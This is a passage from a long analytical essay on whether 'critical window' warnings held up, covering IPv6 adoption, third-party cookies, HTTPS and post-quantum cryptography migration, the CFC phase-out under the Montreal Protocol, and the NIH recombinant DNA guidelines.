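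The internet was also growing so quickly that engineers spent most of their effort keeping up with demand, according to CircleID's *How much longer is this IPv6 transition going to take* (2022). Since the stopgaps had dealt with the immediate shortage, they put expansion ahead of IPv6.

NAT connects IPv4 users only to other IPv4 users, so all of its benefit goes to those who stay on IPv4. Converters between IPv4 and IPv6, by contrast, help IPv6 because they reduce the number of people who have to act. Companies such as Cloudflare, which deliver other companies' websites from their own servers, can offer a site over both protocols even if its owner supports only one.

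### IPv6 in 2026

On 28 March 2026, the share of users reaching Google over native IPv6 passed half for the first time, at 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). APNIC measured 42% in April. Unlike Google, APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. A commenter on APNIC's article adds that Google's figure largely misses China, where IPv6 is spreading quickly.

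Both figures describe users who can connect over IPv6. IPv6's share of traffic depends on where one measures. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at the Seattle exchange, one of the larger points where networks connect. Measurements at exchanges probably understate IPv6's share, because big video and other content companies support IPv6 and keep copies of their material inside internet providers' networks, so repeat viewings may not cross an exchange.

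IPv6 adoption varies widely by country, which fits the account of incentives above. Older providers had invested in IPv4 and wanted a return on it, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* attributes the milestone, reached on 28 October, to two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training.

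Another commenter on APNIC's article fitted a straight line to the global data since 2018 and found growth of about 10 percentage points every three years. At that rate, IPv6 would reach everyone in the early 2040s. APNIC Labs (2024) presented slides with a similar line ending in 2045 and suggested that this might be the course "we're now locked into".

Engineers in the early 1990s feared that the internet would have to stop growing unless it changed protocols. The verdict on continued growth is *stayed open*. The deadline was real and the working group had estimated it well, but stopgaps let the internet grow past it. The verdict on a single network where every machine has its own public address is *narrowed*. People can still get such a network, but decades later than the planners hoped and after paying for two systems in the meantime. IPv4 is also clear evidence of lock-in, since many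 engineers wanted to leave it and had an alternative ready but could not get everyone else to switch.

### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads again on the next visit. Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, invented it in 1994 so that sites could remember things like the contents of a shopping basket. Many web pages load images or advertisements from another company's server, and that server can store its own cookie, called a third-party cookie. If the same advertising company appears on thousands of sites, it can use this cookie to recognise the same browser on all of them.

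The IETF saw the danger of third-party cookies early. Its first cookie standard, RFC 2109, written by Montulli and David Kristol and published in February 1997, required browsers to refuse them by default, though browsers could let users turn them on. But the IETF has no power to enforce its standards, and the two leading browser makers, Netscape and Microsoft, left third-party cookies on. Advertising networks already used them and objected to the rule. A revised standard in 2000 kept much the same restriction and had as little effect. In 2011 the IETF dropped the restriction and left the decision to each browser maker.

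By then a large industry used these cookies to choose advertisements and measure whether they worked. In a 2019 experiment, Google found that disabling the cookies cut the advertising revenue of 500 large publishers by 52% on average. Google sells advertising, so it had an interest in the result, but publishers had good reason to worry even if the true figure was half that.

Some browsers restricted third-party cookies anyway. Apple's Safari did so from its launch in 2003 and blocked them completely in 2020. Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default in 2019. Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome, the most widely used browser, would phase out third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the date three times. In July 2024 it dropped the plan and proposed to ask users to choose, and in April 2025 it dropped that proposal too, leaving the existing settings in place.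 That October it retired most of the technologies it had developed as replacements.

Chrome's case resembles 1983 in that one company, Google, could switch off third-party cookies for most of the web with a software update, but many other parties had a say in whether it did. Google also sells advertising, and its rivals argued that it would gain from the change because it could still collect data from people using its own services. In 2022 Google promised the British competition regulator that it would not remove the cookies until the regulator's concerns were settled.

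RFC 2109 set a default and made no claim about a closing window. But a claim in 1997 that the default had to be fixed before an industry came to depend on it would have been largely right. The verdict is *narrowed* because people who use Safari or Firefox now have protection much like what the IETF wanted, while Chrome users have to find a setting. This case comes closer than IPv4 to the avoidable mistakes that Liebowitz and Margolis called third-degree path dependence, because the better default was written down in advance and would have taken almost no effort to adopt. It is still debatable whether that default was better for everyone, since advertising paid for many free websites.

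### Encryption, where two ends can move alone

Web encryption spread much faster than IPv6. HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. In Google's figures for Chrome, 30% to 45% of page loads used HTTPS in 2015. By about 2020 the share was 95% to 99%, where it has stayed.

A browser and a server can agree to use encryption without involving anyone else. When they connect, the browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks one it also supports. If either is out of date, they can fall back on an older method. The benefit starts with the first connection, while a network that adopts IPv6 has to wait for others to adopt it before it can drop IPv4. Because a few companies make most browsers and a few others run a large share of the servers, a handful of decisions can change most of the traffic. In late 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began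 giving away the certificates that sites need. In 2018, Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure".

The same arrangement is now helping engineers replace the encryption itself. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and a website prove its identity. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any practical time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum algorithms use different problems, and the US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards for them in August 2024.

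Cloudflare began testing post-quantum key agreement in 2019 and turned it on for all its customers in 2022, according to its post *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC* (2026). Browsers took years to follow, partly because the longer messages exposed bugs in existing network software. In early 2024, the new method protected only about 2% of the relevant connections to Cloudflare. That April, Chrome turned it on by default for desktop users. A year later, the method protected more than a third of human web traffic to Cloudflare, and in October 2025 that share passed half. Post-quantum key agreement went from almost nothing to half in under two years, while IPv6 took about 14 years to do the same among Google's users.

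Digital signatures are harder to move. They prove who issued a certificate or a record, so the issuers and everyone who checks the signatures must support the new method. The new signatures are also much larger: one made with NIST's ML-DSA-44 algorithm takes 2,420 bytes, while a common type in use today takes 64. Cloudflare reports in its post that its service for looking up web addresses has started to accept these signatures as a first step, but that they have had far less testing than key exchange. Cloudflare aims to complete its migration by 2029.

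In December 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They moved their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

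Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records the support of eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare. Three days earlier, the government had urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible. The eight companies include the makers of the main browsers and several of the largest server operators, who make up much of the group that has to act on the web.

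Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves less than seven months, about half the time between Postel's plan and the 1983 switch. Nobody yet knows whether they will meet that deadline. Even if they do, they will have shown only how fast a company can change systems it controls. They start with an advantage that the IPv6 planners lacked, because the replacement already handles a large share of everyday traffic. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the internet was already changing its algorithms.

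People who rush also risk settling on a replacement before anyone has tested it properly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found in July with one of the company's models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum signatures. No production system used HAWK, but a rush to adopt it a year earlier would have created a second migration.

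The call to hurry is a critical window claim without a date. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact timing of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot estimate how long it will take someone else to find the same weaknesses. The window for protecting future traffic has stayed open so far. But changing the algorithm cannot protect encrypted traffic that someone recorded before the switch. If the old encryption on those recordings can be broken, the window for keeping them secret has already closed.

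## CFCs and harm that stays in the air

Closing a factory does not remove the gas it has already released, just as new encryption does not protect old recordings. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best-documented case of such a gas. Manufacturers began selling them around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and later put them into spray cans, plastic foam and cleaning solvents. The damage CFCs do to the ozone layer is a stock harm, meaning it comes from an accumulated quantity and persists after people cut off the source.

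### The 1974 warning

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a short paper in *Nature* on what happens to CFCs after their release. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these gases down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Up there the light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule, and the atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

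Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, and in September 1974 they called for a ban on releasing them. They argued that governments should not wait until a loss of ozone had been measured. By the time instruments could distinguish a decline from ozone's natural variation, the air would hold enough CFCs to go on causing damage for decades, even if all releases stopped. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, wanted to wait for the measurements, but it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

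This is incomplete as a critical window claim. It has an outcome (an ozone layer without serious damage) and a physical cause that puts the outcome out of reach, but no deadline. The way the gas accumulates suggests there wasn't one.

### The arithmetic of delay

The simplest model treats the atmosphere as a single box. If C is the amount of gas in the box, E the amount people emit each year, and τ the average time a molecule stays there, then

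dC/dt = E − C/τ

The last term means that the atmosphere removes a fraction 1/τ of the gas each year. For CFC-11, one of the two most widely used CFCs, τ is about 52 years, so the atmosphere removes slightly less than 2% of it each year.

Suppose that governments put off a ban for ten years and that emissions stay constant in the meantime. The contributions of different years simply add up in this model, so the extra decade can be worked out separately from everything else in the air. At the end of it, the amount left from those ten years is

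52 × (1 − e^(−10/52)) ≈ 9.1 years' worth of emissions

Fifty years after that, with no further emissions, it is

9.1 × e^(−50/52) ≈ 3.5 years' worth

More than a third of the gas from the decade of delay is therefore still there half a century later.

In this model, if emissions have grown at a steady rate g for a long time, the atmosphere removes only a fraction 1 / (1 + gτ) of each year's emissions. CFC production grew by roughly 10% a year before 1974, which makes that fraction about 16% for CFC-11. Emissions of CFC-11 would therefore have had to fall by 84% at once just to stop the amount in the air from rising.

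The equation is the same for every year. A tonne released in 1985 has the same effect as a tonne released in 1975, ten years later, so each year of delay adds about as much gas as the one before. People who called for immediate action in 1974 were right, and they would have been right to do so in 1980. The damage may rise faster than the amount of gas, as it did over Antarctica, but the case for acting quickly doesn't depend on a threshold.

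The box leaves out some delays that make the problem worse. CFCs take several years to reach the stratosphere, and much of what factories made stayed in refrigerators and foam and leaked out long after production. These products are an installed base, like the IPv4 machines, but they do harm even when their owners want to be rid of them.

### From spray cans to a phase-out

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s. They were easy to change because manufacturers could use cheap hydrocarbon gases or a hand pump instead, and some switched before any law required it. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all sprays, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. But other uses kept growing, and by 1987 world production was back near its 1974 level.

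Meanwhile the scientific case seemed to weaken. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at current rates would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone, and advised that waiting up to two years to regulate would do little extra harm. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979, then lowered it in stages to between 2% and 4% by 1984. These revisions reflect the early ignorance that Collingridge described, and officials who wanted to wait could always cite the latest one.

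Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but limited no chemicals, because the countries that had banned CFC sprays and the European Community could not agree on what to control. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this loss, now known as the ozone hole. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains the chemistry the models lacked. A ring of wind around Antarctica traps very cold air in which clouds form, and reactions involving the cloud particles enable chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone.

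Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs and how long they last, but no one had foreseen where the worst damage would occur. If ozone had declined slowly and evenly, as the models of 1984 implied, the treaty might well have taken longer.

Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required developed countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. It required only a freeze on halons, bromine compounds found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. Scientists still disputed the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers were flying instruments through it that month, and their evidence implicating chlorine came out after the signing.

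Those cuts were too small to stop the build-up. If CFC-11 emissions stayed roughly flat between 1974 and 1987, the box model's estimate is that in 1987 the atmosphere was removing CFC-11 at about a third of the rate at which it was being emitted. Halving emissions would therefore only have slowed the increase. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline to the start of 1996, with exemptions for a few essential uses.

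### How the parties tightened the treaty

The parties could move that fast because Article 2(9) of the protocol lets them "adjust" the limits on any chemical already on the treaty's lists. A party has to circulate its proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties must try for consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote. Since London, the two-thirds has had to include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, and no parliament has to ratify it.

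Adding a new chemical to the lists requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting used both procedures. It sped up the CFC phase-out through an adjustment, which took effect for all parties in March 1991. It added controls on newly listed chemicals, such as the solvent methyl chloroform, through an amendment, which took effect in August 1992.

Few agreements between governments are this easy to revise. The 1963 test-ban treaty gives each of its three original parties a veto over amendments. A rule issued by a single agency, such as the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, is even easier to revise than the protocol. In practice the parties to the protocol have acted by consensus, so the voting rule has mattered mainly through the threat of a vote.

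The rules that would apply if the parties could not agree also favoured control. If the London talks had failed, the 1987 schedule would have stayed in force, with its cuts still to come. A country that wanted weaker limits needed a new agreement.

A country could still have refused to join or withdrawn, so the procedure doesn't explain why governments kept agreeing to more. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes a protocol that has evolved with science, technology and problems of implementation. Technology probably mattered most in the early years, because phasing out a chemical is much easier once a substitute exists.

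### Substitutes, trade and money

DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, shelved most of the work around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed it in 1986. CFCs were cheap, so nobody would pay more for a replacement until a law made CFCs scarce. The partial cuts of 1987 created a market for substitutes, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Electronics companies went further than chemical makers had expected by finding ways to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

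CFCs were entrenched in Collingridge's sense because refrigeration, air conditioning and much of the foam industry depended on them. But they had almost none of the increasing returns that kept IPv4 in place. A refrigerator with a new refrigerant keeps food cold whether or not the neighbours still use the old one. Each factory could switch on its own, and a few dozen companies made nearly all the world's supply. The obstacle was cost, which a government can reduce or impose.

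The protocol also made it expensive to stay outside. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, so increasing returns worked in the treaty's favour.

Developing countries objected that they would be paying for damage that richer countries had done. The London meeting therefore set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both had done by 1992. The fund resembles the sponsor in Arthur's model, who pays people to adopt an option they would otherwise find too expensive. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* lists the World Bank and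 the UN Development Programme among the bodies that carry out the fund's projects. In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Of this, $335 million is left over from earlier years.

### The substitutes become a problem

The first widely used substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere but still deplete some ozone there. The Copenhagen meeting added them to the treaty by amendment, and in 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring the HCFC phase-out forward by ten years. Industry moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), HFCs don't deplete ozone themselves but are very powerful greenhouse gases.

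By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year, partly because the protocol was phasing out the alternatives. HFCs were not on the protocol's lists, so the parties could not control them by adjusting existing limits, and an ozone treaty had no obvious authority over gases that do not deplete ozone. After seven years of negotiation, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) traces the amendment's legal basis to the Vienna Convention, which covers harm to health and the environment, including changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

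The amendment requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80%, and a smaller group has until 2047 to cut them by 85%. According to the secretariat's briefing, annual HFC emissions would have nearly tripled without the amendment, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Ten years after the amendment was adopted, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it. The other 23 are not bound by it, whereas an adjustment would have bound all 198 within about a year.

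The choice of HFCs therefore narrowed later options without producing lock-in. The delay in replacing HFCs also left less gas in the air than the delay over CFCs. HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, stays in the air for about 14 years on average. In the box model, ten years of constant emissions leave 7.1 years' worth in the air at the end of the decade and 0.2 years' worth fifty years after that, though the heat the gas traps warms the oceans for longer.

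### Worlds without the treaty

Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) estimated what the protocol achieved by modelling the atmosphere without it, assuming that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe polar depletion lasts all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics also collapses, because the air there becomes cold enough for the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

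Paul Young and colleagues (2021) added the effect on plants. Stronger ultraviolet light slows plant growth, so forests and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. They estimated that the resulting carbon dioxide would have warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of the direct warming from CFCs. The plant result is less certain than the chemistry because it extrapolates to ultraviolet levels far above those in most experiments.

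Both simulations are poor counterfactuals for testing a claim about a critical window. They assume that every government would do nothing for decades as ozone disappeared, which is hard to believe given how quickly governments responded to the ozone hole. They measure the difference between controlling CFCs and never controlling them, but someone deciding in 1987 whether to act or wait would have needed to know the consequences of a later or weaker treaty.

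Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) came closer to that question. They modelled skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe under three sets of rules:

| Rules | Main limit on CFCs in developed countries | Modelled effect on skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | None | Up to four times as many cases a year by 2100 |
| Montreal, 1987 | Use cut by half from 1998 | Up to twice as many by 2100 |
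| Copenhagen, 1992 | Production ends by 1996 | Almost 10% more at the peak, around 2060 |

On these figures, skin cancer would still have kept rising under the 1987 treaty as signed. Later revisions removed most of that increase. The study assumes that the 1987 terms would otherwise have stayed the same, which is also unlikely, but the assumption is needed to isolate the effect of the revision rule. A treaty with the same first terms that required unanimous ratification of every change might have produced a result between the second and third rows.

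In the table, the 10% peak also comes decades after the peak in ozone loss, because skin cancer usually appears long after the exposure that caused it.

### Later leaks

In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Someone was making it again, although production for almost all uses should have ended worldwide in 2010. Later measurements traced roughly half the increase in emissions to eastern China, where investigators had found foam factories using the gas. By 2019, global emissions had dropped close to their earlier level.

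*Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2019, simulated the damage and found that the extra gas had made almost no difference to ozone by then. Foam, which releases its CFC-11 slowly, posed the greater risk. If the factories had been making foam, they must have produced about six times as much gas as had shown up in the air. If they had then taken another ten years to stop, they would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about two years.

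A legal source of emissions is now doing more damage than the illegal one. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 3.6% in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, and estimate that these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven). Some of the feedstock is used to make the gases that replaced CFCs and HCFCs. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Western likened this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

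The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so abolishing it would probably take an amendment. Governments could still require factories to leak less. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* recommends tighter controls of this kind, as well as recovering and destroying the CFCs still in old equipment.

Correcting such mistakes depends on noticing them. The monitoring network that detected the CFC-11 emissions has gaps, particularly in the global South, and the parties failed to agree on new stations at their November 2026 meeting, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, one of the strongest greenhouse gases under the treaty, also differ for unexplained reasons.

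### Recovery and the verdicts

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The amount already in the air is falling much more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has dropped by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

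A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference to the weather, in particular an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica. In the same announcement, Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

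The verdict on a treaty to end CFC production is *stayed open*. Governments took thirteen years after the first warning to agree on a treaty that required only partial cuts, yet they agreed on a nearly complete phase-out five years later. If the Montreal talks had collapsed, the evidence from the Antarctic flights would have reached the same governments within weeks. A treaty two or three years later seems more likely than no treaty.

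Molina and Rowland wanted to avoid serious ozone loss, and the verdict on that outcome is *closed*. Avoiding it was no longer possible by the early 1980s, before anyone had published a measurement of the hole. The verdict on restoring the ozone layer is *narrowed*, because restoration is still possible but will take until the middle of the century or later.

The political and physical windows were therefore largely independent. Governments lost little bargaining power by waiting, but they could not take back what people had emitted in the meantime. If CFC-11 emissions were constant between 1974 and 1987, the box model implies that about 5.4 of those thirteen years' emissions are still in the air in 2026. An immediate ban would have prevented much of this, though not all, because old refrigerators and foam would have kept leaking. No adjustment to the protocol can now undo the exposure behind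 the skin cancers that Slaper and colleagues expect to peak around 2060.

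## Recombinant DNA and rules written to be revised

In June 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in *Science* that people can stop using aerosols and stop splitting the atom, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He meant bacteria carrying recombinant DNA. Biologists had learned to cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species and put the result into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, made a similar argument in the *New York Times* that August. In *Doomsday*, a 1977 article in *Time*, Chargaff asks whether a few scientists had the right to counteract evolution "irreversibly".

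Many molecular biologists feared a different irreversible step, a federal law. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought Congress might stifle the field with inflexible rules based on fear. He preferred guidelines, which NIH could revise more easily. Critics wanted limits before an organism escaped, and the scientists wanted to stop Congress from passing a law it might never correct, but neither side could name a deadline.

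### What recall depends on

A CFC molecule eventually breaks down. An escaped bacterium may die out or multiply, depending on how well it competes. Suppose an escaped strain makes up a share p of the bacteria in some environment, and leaves 1 + s descendants for each one that the ordinary strain leaves. If its share starts at p₀, then after t generations

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × (1 + s)^t

Chargaff's warning holds only if the released strain has a selective advantage (s > 0). At a 1% advantage, a strain that starts as one bacterium in a billion makes up half the population after about 2,100 generations. A rare strain with a 1% disadvantage (s = −0.01) disappears without intervention, its share halving about every 69 generations.

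Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, argued that natural selection would work against recombinant organisms (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). He was so sure the technique was safe that he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA. But bacteria also exchange genes, so a weak strain could pass a gene for antibiotic resistance to a healthier one before dying out, and natural selection would favor that gene in a hospital.

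The critics' argument is stronger for some organisms that nobody could make in 1976. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual share of offspring, so it can spread even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. BIO (2023), an American biotechnology industry association that has little reason to exaggerate the risks of gene drives, told NIH that using them in the field could cause "rapid irreversible population-wide genetic alterations".

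### A pause with a review date

The scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. Berg planned to put the result into *E. coli* but dropped the plan after another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected. At the Gordon Conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy set up a committee under Berg.

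The committee answered in July 1974 with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

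This moratorium was voluntary, but Grace reports that everyone observed it. The letter asked researchers to wait only until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. It also called for an international meeting early the next year to review progress, so scientists who disliked the pause could expect a decision within months.

About 150 scientists attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They voted to replace the moratorium with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. Some of the containment was physical, such as special ventilation and airlocks. The rest was biological and, according to Time, required mutant strains of *E. coli* too disabled to live outside a test tube. The participants also wanted carriers for the DNA that would not readily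 move into other bacteria. These biological measures make s in the formula above strongly negative by design, so they addressed the objection about recall more directly than an airlock could.

James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the final document. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but then changed his mind.

### Rules with no way to change them

NIH had set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to turn the Asilomar principles into rules. The committee agreed on a text in December 1975. Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman, and issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported, though other federal agencies soon adopted them.

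Environmental law arguably required NIH to publish an impact statement first, which could have taken years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson explains that he went ahead without one because scientists were starting to drift away from the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar, and opponents in several towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research if no federal standard appeared. Cambridge in Massachusetts, Ann Arbor and San Diego all held hearings. This too was a critical window claim, but it was better supported than most because Fredrickson could see the window closing.

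The guidelines needed revision within six months. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could become an epidemic pathogen. The guidelines were supposed to be revised frequently, but the text did not explain how. The RAC began work on a new version in January 1977, and NIH published a draft that September. A two-day hearing followed in December. A second draft came out in July 1978. It was open for comment for sixty days and drew 170 letters, and there was another hearing in September. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, thirty months after the originals.

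LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, considers the lack of a procedure for revising the first rules a bigger problem than their strictness. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he suggests that without such a procedure, any proposed revision could look like an attempt to break the rules. He also blames Joseph Califano, an activist health secretary, and members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulator. Two lawsuits under environmental law added to the pressure.

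Fredrickson left the procedure out because he understandably feared that copying the regulatory agencies' formal methods would make the rules rigid. But with no procedure agreed in advance, opponents could challenge how NIH was changing the rules, and by his account "due process" became the main focus of their opposition. The default also helped them, since the strict 1976 rules stayed in force while the argument lasted. Under the Montreal Protocol the default favoured control too, but the parties had agreed in advance how to reach a decision.

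### Notice, meeting, decision

The 1978 text, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, summarises, laid down three steps for future changes:

1. NIH publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a RAC meeting.
2. The RAC discusses the proposal and any public comments in an open session.
3. The NIH director reviews the RAC's recommendation and decides.

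Califano also added fourteen members to the RAC, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson had doubts about lay members, but later thought they had eased the political tension.

NIH had needed thirty months for its first revision. It then issued four new versions in about forty:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Revision procedure added; many experiments judged harmless exempted; lower containment for others |
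| January 1980 | Lower containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12; many researchers using it now notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with additional host organisms; notification rules changed again |
| July 1981 | Research with *E. coli* K-12 and a few other hosts exempted |
| April 1982 | Rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding; some experiments still need prior review |

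About 80% of all studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption removed most of the field from the rules.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group chaired by Susan Gottesman rejected voluntary rules, but the RAC still published a modified version of Baltimore's plan that December. Gottesman's alternative, which kept the rules mandatory, appeared three days later, and in February 1982 the RAC chose it by 17 votes to 3. The procedure had made it easy to relax the rules, but those who wanted to abolish them still had to persuade a mixed committee in public.

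For scientists who wanted looser rules, the verdict is *narrowed* for 1976 to 1978, because the looser rules came late and after much argument, and *stayed open* from 1979.

### How the bills died

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Some would have stopped all the research until its risks had been assessed, and others would have required licences for researchers and laboratories. Califano asked a Senate subcommittee for federal restrictions. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in April 1977, then rewrote it radically. His bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Congress took no action on a milder 1980 bill that would have required companies and other researchers not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work.

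Fredrickson says strong appeals from scientists and their organisations gradually led legislators to lose their enthusiasm. The library's account emphasises divisions within Congress. Some members wanted strict penalties, while others trusted the scientists or thought the matter belonged to local governments. Members also disagreed about whether a federal law should stop towns from setting stricter standards. These explanations are compatible, since a divided legislature is easier to talk out of acting.

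The scientists kept the research free of a federal statute, so the verdict on that outcome is *stayed open*. Their prediction that a law would have crippled the field for good was never tested, and it was not obviously true. The first and most modest bill, which Fredrickson's own staff drafted, would have made its provisions temporary. A strict law with an expiry date might have set the field back a few years, while a permanent one would have needed another act of Congress to undo.

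### What caution cost and why people complied

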